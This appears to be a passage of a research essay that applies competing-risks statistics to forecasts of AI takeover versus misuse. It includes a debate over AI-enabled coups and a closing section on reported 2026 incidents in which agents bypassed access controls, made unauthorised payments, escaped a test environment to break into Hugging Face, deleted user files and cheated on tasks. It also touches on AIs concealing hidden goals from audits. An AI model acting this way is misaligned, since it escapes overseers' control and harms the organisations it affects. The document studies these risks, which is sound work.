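Evidence also suggests that the assumption is only roughly true. When the supplement allows different multipliers before and after age 60, white men's time until death from cancer rises by 22–27% before 60 but only 1–9% after. In the checks that report model fit, no pair of multipliers reproduces the records exactly. A model that fits badly can produce misleadingly narrow bounds by ruling out nearly every pair. Allowing for a small mismatch widened the main range for white men to 11–25%, which still indicates progress.

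The timing offers some independent support. The estimates place most of men's progress in the 1990s, after doctors adopted a better treatment for colorectal cancer, while women's began earlier, as mammograms became routine. But Honoré and Lleras-Muney could not separate the effects of better treatment from those of healthier living, so their results are stronger evidence that cancer became less deadly than they are that the war on cancer caused the improvement.

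Even with these assumptions, we can learn little from the data about what would happen if a major cause of death disappeared. In 2000, about 76% of white men who had reached 45 could expect to survive past 75. The supplement estimates that eliminating cardiovascular disease would have put this figure between 76% and 92%, a gain of anywhere from zero to 16 percentage points. For eliminating cancer, a smaller cause of death, the range is only 79–85%. A forecaster estimating the risk of AI takeover if misuse were eliminated faces this harder kind of question, without records from two periods to compare.

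### When the intervention changes the remaining cause

Peterson's bounds hold under any dependence between the latent times, but only if the intervention leaves the latent time of the remaining cause unchanged.

This condition can still hold when the set of surviving worlds changes. If preventing misuse leaves more fragile worlds exposed to takeover, the bounds already cover the effect, because no individual world has become more prone to takeover. Van Baardewijk and colleagues observe that most papers on competing risks implicitly attribute dependence to unrecorded differences like these between individuals.

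Tight control of model weights does violate it, so the risk of takeover could fall to 20% in the earlier example, below the supposed minimum of 21%. Christiano's estimate of 80–90% is likewise consistent with an upper limit of 46%, because it also assumes that nobody tries to avoid takeover.

The estimates for heart disease have the same limitation. If heart disease disappeared because everyone had stopped smoking, many cancers would disappear too, and more than 92% of white men might survive past 75.

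A forecaster can adapt the bounds to a particular policy by limiting its side effects. In the formula $21 - a + b + c$ from the previous section, where the policy prevents $a$ takeovers and causes $c$ new ones, the number $b$ of misuse-first worlds with a takeover can be anything from 0 to 21. The number of worlds with a takeover is therefore between

$$21 - a + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad 42 - a + c.$$

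If the forecaster is confident that the policy would prevent at most 5 takeovers and cause at most 3, the risk of takeover under the policy is between 16% and 45%. With no limits on $a$ and $c$, the risk could be anything from 0% to 100%.

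## Choosing and stating a dependence assumption

The bounds put the net risk of takeover between 21% and 42%. To narrow that range, a forecaster has to assume something about how takeover and misuse are related. No one can test this assumption using records of first failures, so it should at least be clear enough for others to dispute.

### A ratio of two hazards

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, proposed an assumption that fits into one number. Take all the worlds where the latent time of takeover lies beyond some moment $t$. In some of them misuse would already have struck, and in the rest it would not. The ratio $\rho$ compares the rates at which takeover strikes next in these two groups:

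$$\rho(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T_1 < t+\Delta \mid T_1 \ge t,\ T_2 < t)}{P(t \le T_1 < t+\Delta \mid T_1 \ge t,\ T_2 \ge t)}.$$

The denominator is the cause-specific hazard of takeover, which we can estimate from first failures. The numerator concerns worlds that misuse has already ended, so nobody can observe it. A ratio above 1 means positive dependence, a ratio below 1 means negative dependence, and a ratio of 1 gives the same net risk as independence.

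An interviewer could ask for $\rho$ like this:

> In two groups of possible worlds, no takeover has happened by 2035. In the first group, someone quietly foiled a misuse catastrophe a few years earlier. In the second, there was none to foil. How many times more likely is a takeover in the next year in the first group than in the second?

To turn the answer into a net risk, suppose that takeover and misuse have the same constant cause-specific hazard $\lambda$, and count the whole forecast period as one unit of time. A share $e^{-2\lambda t}$ of worlds is still intact at time $t$. Let $D(t)$ be the share in which misuse would have struck by then but takeover would not. Misuse moves intact worlds into this group at the rate $\lambda e^{-2\lambda t}$, and takeover removes them at $\rho$ times its usual hazard:

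$$D'(t) = \lambda e^{-2\lambda t} - \rho\lambda D(t), \qquad D(0) = 0.$$

If misuse were removed, the worlds that escape takeover would be the intact ones plus those in $D$. Solving the equation gives their share at the end of the period:

$$1 - G_1(\tau) = e^{-2\lambda} + \frac{e^{-2\lambda} - e^{-\rho\lambda}}{\rho - 2}.$$

(When $\rho = 2$, the fraction becomes $\lambda e^{-2\lambda}$.) In the running example $e^{-2\lambda} = 0.58$, which leads to these results:

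| $\rho$ | Misuse-first worlds, out of 21, in which takeover would have followed | Net risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21% |
| ½ | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 28% |
| 5 | 10.2 | 31% |
| 10 | 14.6 | 36% |
| Unlimited | 21 | 42% |

The first and last rows are Peterson's bounds. The net risk changes slowly between them, so a forecaster who can't decide between ratios of 2 and 3 faces a difference of only two percentage points.

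The ratio can change over time. In the fragile-worlds model, misuse strikes only fragile worlds, which fall from half of the intact worlds at the start to 8 of the 58 still intact at the end, so the ratio rises from 2 to 7.25. A constant ratio of 4 would give about the same net risk as the model's 30%, so a single number can be a fair summary even when the true ratio changes a lot.

Timing matters more, and the table assumes that both catastrophes are equally likely throughout the period. If every misuse catastrophe came before the first takeover, a ratio of 3 would give a net risk of 34% instead of 28%, because there would be more time for a takeover to follow. If every takeover came before the first misuse catastrophe, the net risk would be 21% whatever the ratio. Anyone who quotes $\rho$ should therefore state when they expect the catastrophes to happen.

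Slud and Rubinstein thought the ratio was more useful for setting bounds than for producing a single estimate. They tried it on 167 men with advanced prostate cancer, of whom 113 had died of heart attacks and 54 of strokes or pulmonary embolisms. Under independence, 47.5% of the men would have gone 38 months without a fatal heart attack if strokes and pulmonary embolisms had been eliminated. Peterson's bounds for that figure are 35% and 54%. Restricting $\rho$ to values from ½ to 2 narrows the range to 44% to 50%. The same limits on $\rho$ would put the net risk of takeover between 22% and 26%.

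To choose those limits, they suggest imagining the competing event as a shock that multiplies the other event's hazard by $\rho$ from then on. The algebra is correct, but this picture could mislead the forecaster. A real pandemic might close data centres and make takeover less likely for years, but net risk is the risk in a world where the pandemic was prevented, so the data centres stay open. The forecaster should therefore ask what kind of world would have had a pandemic, and leave out the effects of the pandemic itself.

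The ratio determines only the net risk of takeover. Determining the net risk of misuse requires a separate ratio for how often misuse would have followed a prevented takeover.

### Copulas

Statisticians more often describe dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. A result called Sklar's theorem guarantees that every joint distribution has one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses copulas to model how the failure of an AI component spreads through a company's workflow. For latent times, write $S_1(t) = P(T_1 > t)$ and $S_2(t) = P(T_2 > t)$ for the two net survival curves. The copula $C$ then satisfies

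$$H(t_1, t_2) = C\big(S_1(t_1),\, S_2(t_2)\big).$$

If the latent times are independent, $C(u,v) = uv$. A popular alternative is the Clayton copula,

$$C(u,v) = \left(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1\right)^{-1/\theta},$$

which approaches independence as $\theta$ falls towards zero and produces stronger positive dependence as $\theta$ grows.

Statisticians use Kendall's tau to compare the strength of dependence across copulas. For two worlds picked at random, tau is the probability that the world with the earlier latent takeover time also has the earlier latent misuse catastrophe time, minus the probability that it has the later one. Tau runs from −1 to 1 and is zero under independence. For the Clayton copula, it equals $\theta/(\theta+2)$.

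Zheng and Klein (1996), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*, showed that first failures determine the net risks once someone specifies the copula. Their estimator is easiest to follow for the family called Archimedean copulas, each of which has a generator, a decreasing function $\psi$ that turns the copula into a sum. If $S(t)$ is the share of worlds still intact, then

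$$\psi\big(S(t)\big) = \psi\big(S_1(t)\big) + \psi\big(S_2(t)\big).$$

We can compute the left side from the record. It rises whenever a catastrophe occurs, and the estimator assigns each rise to the cause of that catastrophe. Adding up the rises assigned to takeover gives $\psi(S_1)$, and inverting $\psi$ gives the net survival. With $\psi(z) = -\ln z$, the generator for independence, this is d'Alembert's formula.

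In the running example the two causes have equal hazards, so each receives half of $\psi(0.58)$. Sobhan and Acar (2026), in *Conditional copula graphic estimator for semi-competing risks data*, list the generators of three common copulas. The Clayton generator is $(z^{-\theta}-1)/\theta$, so a tau of 0.5, which means $\theta = 2$, gives

$$S_1(\tau) = \left(\frac{0.58^{-2} + 1}{2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx 0.71,$$

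and a net takeover risk of 29%. The same steps with the other generators fill in the table:

| Kendall's tau | Clayton | Frank | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | – | 21% | – |
| −0.25 | – | 22% | – |
| 0 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 27% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 29% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 35% | 37% | 37% |

The choice of copula changes the answer by up to three points, and the strength of dependence changes it by much more. Similarly, Zheng and Klein found in 1995, according to *Permutation Tests Based on the Copula‐Graphic Estimator*, that their estimator was fairly robust to the wrong copula class as long as the strength of dependence was about right. That condition is hard to meet because data on first failures can't determine the strength. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) fairly calls the method a "partial solution". The three copulas in the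 table are all smooth and symmetric, so their agreement understates how much the shape of the dependence could matter.

Few people have intuitions about Kendall's tau, but the Clayton copula can also be described by a hazard ratio. At any moment, the takeover hazard in worlds where misuse would strike at that moment is $1+\theta$ times the hazard in worlds where it would strike later. A tau of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 3. This ratio is not quite the same as $\rho$, which includes all the worlds where misuse would have struck earlier, but the net risks are close, at 29% for a tau of 0.5 and 28% for $\rho = 3$.

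### Shared frailty

A third way to state the assumption is to describe what the two catastrophes have in common. In a shared-frailty model, each world has an unobserved multiplier, its frailty, that scales both hazards. Among worlds with the same frailty, the latent times are independent. The fragile-worlds model is the simplest case, in which half the worlds have a frailty of zero and the other half have twice the average frailty.

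Many statisticians instead let frailty vary smoothly, with a gamma distribution. The latent times then follow a Clayton copula whose $\theta$ is the variance of the frailty. With a variance of 2, half of all worlds have less than half the average hazard, and the most dangerous tenth have at least 2.7 times the average. A forecaster can ask whether possible futures differ that much.

Net risk depends on the shape of the frailty distribution as well as its variance. In the fragile-worlds model, the frailty has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the net risk of takeover is 30%. A gamma frailty with the same mean and variance gives 27%. Net risk is an absolute measure, and in the simulations in *Impact of model misspecification in shared frailty survival models* (2018), choosing the wrong frailty distribution biased absolute measures such as lost life expectancy, but barely affected estimates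 of how risk factors multiply the hazard.

Slud and Rubinstein calculated how far assuming independence could mislead an analyst who overlooked differences in risk between groups. Their example is a population of five equal groups with death rates in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5, at a time when 20% would still be alive if no one left the study for other reasons. If each group also leaves the study at twice its death rate, assuming independence gives an estimated survival of 31%. If the same leaving rates are assigned in reverse order, so that the groups least likely to die leave fastest, the estimate is 9%.

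Both cases were deliberately extreme, and about two thirds of the population left before dying. In milder examples, Slud and Rubinstein found that independence was usually close to the truth. This is somewhat reassuring for the forecaster, since misuse comes first in only 21% of worlds. But the groups in those milder examples differed only modestly, while futures with and without very powerful AI may differ enormously.

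### Would worlds prone to misuse be prone to takeover?

In a drug trial, the sign of the dependence may be obvious. Patients who withdraw because their health is failing would probably have died sooner than the others. Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026) point out in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter* that assuming independence therefore makes the drug look better than it is. For takeover and misuse, there are good arguments for either sign.

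Several conditions could make both catastrophes more likely. Competing developers may skip tests that would have revealed either a misaligned model or one that helps people build weapons. Weak security helps both thieves and AI systems trying to escape. If oversight is poor, nobody may notice what an AI system is doing, whether it is acting for itself or for a criminal.

Uncertainty about AI progress adds to the positive dependence. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing a report from the research organisation Forethought, set out the two dangers in parallel. Humanity develops superhuman AI, the AI is either misaligned or under the control of a small group, and it seizes power for itself or for that group. The first step is the same in both cases. If superhuman AI has only an even chance of arriving before the forecaster's date, and both catastrophes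 require it, then the worlds where it arrives are the fragile ones and the rest are safe. The net risk of takeover would be 30% even if nothing else connected the two catastrophes. (A pandemic might need less capable AI, which would weaken the connection.)

The argument for negative dependence is that misuse needs obedient AI and takeover needs disobedient AI. The model in which takeover never follows rests on the same argument. *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover* says that conditioning on an AI takeover mostly means conditioning on a failure to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept human control. A would-be dictator in such a world could not rely on the AI to help.

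This argument is strongest when both catastrophes involve the same AI systems at about the same time. It is weaker for a pandemic started by a terrorist, who needs help with only one project and can get it from a model that is unreliable in other ways. If the developer trained the model to refuse, the terrorist may even depend on an alignment failure. Obedience can also change between generations of models, so the fact that a model helped someone design a pathogen in 2030 would be weak evidence about whether its successors in 2040 will accept human control.

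The ratio is probably above 1 for pandemics and could be above or below 1 for coups, so a forecaster can give each type its own ratio. If half of the misuse hazard comes from pandemics with a ratio of 3 and half from coups with a ratio of ½, the net risk of takeover is 25%. This is barely more than under independence because the two kinds of dependence nearly cancel out.

### The dispute over AI-enabled coups

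Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* argued about the sign of this dependence in 2025. The dispute began with a claim that preventing coups deserves attention even if rule by a human usurper would be only a tenth as bad as rule by AI. One commenter replied that this logic fails if a coup prevents an AI takeover by ending the race that causes most of the takeover risk, in which case a coup might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. Another argued that if a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value and a takeover would destroy all of it, making coups more likely looks good to anyone who gives takeover more than a 10% chance.

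Another comment pointed out that that number depends on assuming coups replace takeovers and safe futures at the same rate. In the running example, this means takeover would have followed in 27% of the misuse-first worlds, the same proportion as in the other 79 worlds.

Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the post, accepted that the risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a coup, but denied that coups equally replace futures with and without an AI takeover. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with enormous power and can't have many people oversee it, because most people would oppose the plan. If the AI were misaligned, it could easily keep that power. If it hands the power over, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely with or without the coup. On this view, successful coups mostly replace futures that would have been safe from AI takeover.

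Finnveden's second reason for the lower risk is that the coup would end the race within the country. Unlike the argument about alignment, this reason doesn't bear on $\rho$. If someone prevents the coup, the race continues, so the end of the race can't reduce the net risk of takeover.

Another participant doubted that a successful coup is strong evidence of alignment, because a misaligned AI might find it convenient to take over a country through a human leader and keep using that leader while it gathered more power. The participant thought a coup was stronger evidence that the world had neglected basic precautions. Almost nobody wants a coup, and there are practical ways to prevent one, such as better security and audits of AI systems for hidden goals, some of which would also make AI takeover less likely. A world that has let a coup happen has probably neglected these measures, so it has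 probably neglected basic alignment work too.

Finnveden answered that the puppet-leader case depends on how the event is defined. If the AI systems are bound to end up in control, one could call it an AI takeover, and the original argument stands. If one calls it a human takeover, an AI takeover is likely to follow. The practical conclusion is the same either way, as we can check with the fragile-worlds figures. Suppose that 4 of the 9 misuse-first worlds in which AI takeover would have followed are coups with puppet leaders, and that the AI systems would have won even without the coup. Reclassifying these 4 worlds as AI takeovers raises the crude risk of takeover from 21% to 25% and reduces the number of worlds where takeover would have followed misuse from 9 to 5. The net risk stays at 30%.

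A co-author of the post argued that measures against coups usually reduce the risk of AI takeover as well. Audits, protection of model weights from tampering, and clear rules for military AI all make it harder for any person or AI to seize power. A person attempting a coup might also train AI systems to conceal their loyalties and pass audits, which is dangerous if those systems turn out to have goals of their own. The co-author's main exception was a single centralised AI project, which would probably make coups more likely and misalignment less likely. If possible futures differ mainly in how centralised AI development is, the dependence between the two risks would be negative.

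The two inferences compete because Finnveden's is about whether the AI obeyed, while the reply is about whether institutions were careful. Finnveden's seems stronger if the coup depended on AI at every step and left the AI with no further use for the coup's leader. The reply seems stronger if a general used AI for planning but relied on human soldiers, since the AI never had the chance to keep the power.

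Whether the original argument holds could depend on how their disagreement is resolved. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 21 misuse-first worlds are coups. If a coup is a tenth as bad as a takeover, coups avert more harm than they cause only if takeover would otherwise have happened in more than about two of the 21. That requires a ratio above roughly 0.7. Independence meets this condition, but the negative dependence that Finnveden describes might not.

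### What a sensitivity analysis should report

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the answer under a range of assumptions. Zhang and colleagues describe how Huang and Zhang did this in 2008, refitting a standard regression model with each plausible correlation between the event and the competing one. For the forecaster, ratios from ½ to 5 seem reasonable given the arguments above, and they give a net risk of takeover between 22% and 31%. Someone who finds Finnveden convincing might start the range below ½.

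The range should include both positive and negative dependence unless there is a good reason to exclude one. Software can exclude one by accident. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survival Prognostic Prediction with Gene Selection* uses the Clayton copula with tau from 0 to 1, and notes that this form of the copula permits only positive dependence. An analyst who applied the same method to coups would never get a net takeover risk below 24%.

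It also helps to report the point at which a conclusion would change. If a government would act only on a takeover risk above 30%, readers need to know that this requires a ratio above about 4. They can then argue about whether 4 is believable without agreeing on a best estimate. A full statement might read:

If misuse is prevented from [year] and nothing else changes, the risk of takeover by [date] is 26%, assuming that takeover is twice as likely at any moment in worlds where misuse would already have caused a catastrophe as in worlds where it would not. The risk is 22% if takeover is half as likely in those worlds, and 31% if it is five times as likely. It exceeds 30% only if takeover is more than about four times as likely. These figures assume that both catastrophes are equally likely throughout the period.

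Some forecasters will want to combine the cases. If they give the ratios ½, 2 and 5 weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, the average net risk is 26.5%. They should report the separate figures beside this average, because more records of first failures would not correct the weights.

Varying only $\rho$ can still make an estimate look more certain than it is, because the form of the model also matters. Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) estimated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, using three structures for the hazard. The first has a dangerous period, a "time of perils". In the second, the world moves between stages with competing risks, and in the third, the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance develop. All three use the extinction forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median probability of collapse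 ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.49 across the models, a wider spread than the uncertainty within any one of them.

Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term existential risk mostly reflects the modeller's choice of structure. The study also included a parameter linking extinction as the forecasters understood it to collapse as defined in the model. The data barely changed the estimate of that parameter, much as data on first failures barely change an estimate of $\rho$.

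The gap between 0.01 and 0.49 may exaggerate the effect of structure, though. The study labels the lowest figure "post-alignment", which suggests it assumes the alignment problem has been solved, so the two extremes may not be fully comparable. Small differences in annual hazard also add up over a thousand years. A constant hazard of 0.07% a year gives a 49% chance of collapse over that time, but only about 1.3% over twenty years.

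## Evidence that could narrow the range

We can observe only one world, and neither AI takeover nor misuse has ended it, so we have no record of AI catastrophes. A theorem about what can't be learned from such a record may therefore seem irrelevant. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add that analysts have not imagined some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, partly because people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. On this view, a forecaster should question the basis for the 21% estimate before considering what it omits.

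The crude risks are judgements, but Tsiatis's theorem shows that even complete data on them would not determine the net risk. Better forecasts of which catastrophe comes first would therefore not be enough. A net estimate also requires some other kind of evidence, or a judgement about dependence.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest improving the judgement by having one team write catastrophe scenarios and having insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each one is. They favour scenarios with plenty of causal and counterfactual detail, so the team could say whether a takeover would have followed if someone had prevented a misuse catastrophe. The forecaster would still be guessing, but the guess would be easier to criticise. Researchers in economics, medicine and engineering have tried several ways of replacing the guess with data.

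### Factors that affect the two risks differently

Tsiatis's proof uses only the time and cause of each failure. Medical and economic records usually contain more, such as a patient's blood pressure or a jobseeker's benefits. Heckman and Honoré proved in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* that this extra information can reveal the net risks if it enters in a particular way:

$$P(T_1 > t_1,\ T_2 > t_2 \mid x) = K\!\left(e^{-Z_1(t_1)\,\phi_1(x)},\ e^{-Z_2(t_2)\,\phi_2(x)}\right).$$

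Here $x$ stands for the measured factors, $\phi_j(x)$ for how much they multiply the danger from cause $j$, and $Z_j$ for how that danger builds up over time. The function $K$ describes the dependence between the causes, which must be the same for every value of $x$.

Heckman and Taber outline the proof. At the start no case has failed, so the survivors aren't a selected group. Comparing the rate of failure from cause 1 at that moment across cases with different factors gives $\phi_1$, and the same comparison for cause 2 gives $\phi_2$. Next, the proportions of cases still intact at a fixed date, across every combination of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, trace out $K$. Finally, in cases where $\phi_2$ is close to zero, cause 2 has almost no chance of occurring first, so the timing of their failures shows the effect of cause 1 alone.

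The last step of the proof needs cases in which one cause is almost absent while the other is not, and cases with every other mixture of the two risks. Heckman and Taber say that one factor is enough if it has no upper or lower limit and affects the causes differently. This looks like a mistake, because a single factor can only trace a curve through the combinations of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, so the proof needs at least two. *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model* (Abbring and Van den Berg, 2003) relaxes the conditions for models in which the causes depend on each other only through unobserved frailty. It also covers subjects who go through the process more than once, such as people who lose several jobs.

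Two yes-or-no factors can be enough under stronger assumptions, according to Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*. One factor must act only on the first cause and the other only on the second, and the dependence must follow an Archimedean copula from a known family. Imagine many worlds in four groups. Some have an alignment programme that affects only takeover, some have biodefence that affects only misuse, some have both and some have neither. Suppose that 58% of the worlds with neither measure stay intact, and 65% of the worlds with either one alone. If the risks are independent, then $0.65^2/0.58$, or 73%, of the worlds with both measures stay intact. Under a Clayton copula with a tau of 0.5, the figure is

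$$\left(2 \times 0.65^{-2} - 0.58^{-2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx 75\%.$$

Positive dependence makes the two measures work better together, because a world that escapes one catastrophe is often prone to the other. The group with both measures therefore shows how strong the dependence is. But 73% and 75% are so close that a researcher using only these proportions would need about 7,400 worlds in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. Akhmedov likewise warns that the data provide little information about dependence when either factor has a small effect.

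Adding more dates, or the cause of each failure, produces more equations than unknowns, so the data can contradict Akhmedov's assumptions. Lindqvist's claim that assumptions of this kind are never testable applies only to records that contain nothing but times and causes. A contradiction doesn't show whether the copula family or one of the claims about the factors is wrong, and agreement doesn't prove the assumptions right.

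Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, use weaker assumptions to compare how strongly different factors affect a risk. Suppose two measurable factors, such as spending on two kinds of alignment research, affect takeover but neither misuse nor the dependence between the two risks. Extra spending changes the proportion of worlds still intact at a given date by its effect on the net risk of takeover, multiplied by the probability that a world where takeover would occur on that date has escaped misuse until then. That multiplier is the same for both kinds of research, so it cancels when their effects are divided. If a small increase in the first kind saves two worlds in every hundred and the same increase in the second saves one, the first lowers the net risk of takeover twice as much. This comparison holds for any copula, but it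 leaves the net risk itself unknown.

AI offers little of what these methods need. Security varies between developers and laws vary between countries, but a takeover that began at one developer or in one country would end the record for all of them, so they aren't separate cases. Factors that affect only one catastrophe are also hard to find. Biodefence, for example, could also stop a misaligned AI system from using a pathogen, and alignment research could also make AI a more dependable tool for a coup.

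### Assuming the shape of the risks

Tsiatis allowed the latent times to have any joint distribution. Zhang and colleagues stress that the net risks can become identifiable once a researcher assumes a specific form for that distribution. For example, if the logarithms of the two latent times jointly follow a normal distribution, there are five unknowns: a mean and a variance for each cause, and a correlation. A researcher can calculate five numbers from the first failures: the share due to cause 1, and the mean and variance of the logged failure times for each cause. These are enough to solve for the correlation.

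The same five numbers would give a different correlation under a different assumed distribution, and no one knows what distribution AI catastrophes follow. Zhang and colleagues report that known conditions for identifying the dependence cover many common distributions but not the Gompertz, in which the hazard grows exponentially. A forecaster who expects the danger to grow with AI capabilities might well choose the Gompertz. Zhang and colleagues also cite a result by Wang for cases where one cause would occur at a constant rate, the assumption that suits AI least. A constant rate isn't enough by itself, because in Lindqvist's example it still left a range of possible values.

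Zhang and colleagues also note that maximum likelihood, the standard method, often gives unstable estimates of the correlation. They instead match the five numbers in many resampled versions of the data, then choose among four ranges for the correlation by counting how many resamples support each. Together the ranges cover only −0.1 to 0.9, so this method could not detect the strong negative dependence that some people expect between coups and takeover.

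Machine learning doesn't remove the problem. In *HACSurv*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2025) train neural networks to learn copulas from competing-risks data. They concede that nothing guarantees they will find the true copula without further assumptions, but argue that allowing for dependence still reduces error. Their experiments with simulated data support this for similar cases. To judge whether takeover and misuse are similar, we would need to know how the two risks depend on each other, which is what the data can't identify in the first place.

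An assumption made for convenience can determine the dependence between risks before any data are examined. Researchers commonly assume that a factor multiplies a cause-specific hazard by the same amount at every date. Lo, Wilke and Emura (2025), in *On the implications of proportional hazards assumptions for competing risks modelling*, show that this can leave only independent or degenerate models. A Clayton copula fits the assumption only if the risks are independent, while a Gumbel copula can fit it with dependent risks, provided the hazards of the two causes also keep a fixed ratio. If researchers make the same assumption about subdistribution hazards, a popular alternative based on the crude risks, the risks must be perfectly dependent.

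The fragile-worlds model shows why assuming a constant hazard ratio is so restrictive. Suppose lax regulation doubles both hazards inside fragile worlds. At first, the recorded hazard of takeover is twice as high under lax regulation. But lax regulation also uses up the fragile worlds faster, so about one of the original 50 is still intact at the forecaster's date, instead of eight. By then the recorded hazard is 36% of what it would be under normal regulation. An analyst who assumes a constant ratio therefore rules this model out, probably without meaning to.

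### When the first failure does not end the process

Some records show both events in the same case. A leukaemia patient who relapses can still die, and doctors see both dates. Statisticians call these semi-competing risks, because death prevents a later relapse but relapse doesn't prevent a later death. Doctors can therefore compare the death rates of patients who have and haven't relapsed. The ratio of these rates is $\rho$ from the previous section, and here both rates can be estimated from the data. Doctors still can't see when the patients who died without relapsing would have relapsed.

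A misuse disaster that the world recovers from would be like a patient's relapse, since a takeover could still follow and people could compare the takeover rate before and after the disaster. But just as a relapse may cause the patient's death, the disaster could itself change the takeover rate, for example by leading to new restrictions on AI. The ratio of the two rates would include that effect, which net risk leaves out.

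Richer records can also fail to identify what a researcher wants to know. In some experiments, researchers kill some animals at chosen times to check them for disease, and also examine the animals that die naturally. Peter Clifford proved in *PNAS* in 1977 that these records can't determine how quickly animals move between health and illness, or how quickly they die in each state, as Yandell (1982) explains in *Nonidentifiability of lethality in the Survival Experiment with Serial Sacrifice*.

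Suppose half the mice in each of two colonies have a disease, and only sick mice die, at a rate of 1% a day. In one colony, healthy mice fall ill at 0.5% a day and sick ones never recover. In the other, healthy mice fall ill at 5% a day and sick ones recover at 4.5% a day. Half the mice in each colony remain sick and the death rates are the same, so researchers who examine each mouse only once can't tell the colonies apart. Yet a sick mouse lives another 100 days on average in the first colony and 190 in the second.

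Yandell also shows how much error can come from assuming that mice fall ill only when they are examined. Under this assumption, irradiated 400-day-old mice with an endocrine tumour have a 30% chance of dying within 50 days. If just 2% of the tumour-free mice developed a tumour and died during those 50 days, the true chance would be about 1%. Yandell suggests monitoring each animal several times while it is alive. Safety tests that examine each AI model only once, on release, have a similar weakness because they don't show how that model changes over time.

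### Misuse and misalignment in recent incidents

Small AI incidents don't prevent later ones, so the same developer can have incidents of both misuse and misaligned behaviour. If the two kinds of incident cluster in the same developers or models, or where the same safeguards are missing, that might be evidence of positive dependence between misuse and misalignment catastrophes.

OpenAI has published a list of misaligned behaviour by its agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases between January and early October 2026, most of them in May or June. In one, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered most of the cases months later.

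Misalignment incidents seem to cluster. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had reduced safeguards, and training had reinforced some of the cheating behind the break-in. But rewarding a model for cheating doesn't obviously make it easier for people to misuse, so this shared cause may not link catastrophes from misalignment to those from misuse. Weak monitoring might link them, since it could miss both. OpenAI's list can't be used to check this, because all 19 cases are misalignment.

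Adding a list of misuse incidents and counting both kinds of incident by model could mislead. An internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, and members of the public had no opportunity to misuse it. Including such models might make the dependence look negative merely because outsiders can't reach them. Popular models have the opposite problem. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, and OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that it deleted users' files without consent. But as OpenAI's flagship model, it had many more chances to go wrong.

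Incident counts by developer depend on who discloses what. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Models from both developers also attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). Sometimes the target reports the incident. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the research group Epoch AI described three events from October that occurred during another company's evaluation.

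The law does little to fill the gaps. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the watchdog Midas Project as saying that US transparency laws would not cover such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that European developers' reports go to the authorities rather than the public, and the rules do not cover misalignment that causes no security breach or measurable harm.

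Standard tests avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same opportunities to fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a model helps attackers with chemical weapons and how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon gave help in 5.7% of the chemical weapons attacks and cheated in 8.0% of runs, compared with 1.4% and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon is worse on both, as one would expect under positive dependence, but two models are far too few to establish a pattern. Cheating does seem to cluster by developer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheat least all come from those two companies. OpenAI has both 19 published cases and the model that cheats least, which is another reason not to rank developers by their published incidents.

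Even a strong pattern across models would be weak evidence about $\rho$, which measures dependence across possible worlds. In the fragile-worlds model, for example, the dependence appears only when we compare fragile worlds with safe ones. All the developers we can observe share one world, with the same state of alignment science and roughly the same pace of progress, so comparing them can't reveal dependence that comes from those conditions. Conversely, if every world has a few careless developers who suffer both kinds of incident, the two kinds will be correlated across developers even if no world is more dangerous than another.

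People also learn from small incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI delayed some training runs, restricted internet access and spent more on monitoring. One incident may therefore make the next less likely, whereas an irreversible catastrophe leaves no chance to improve.

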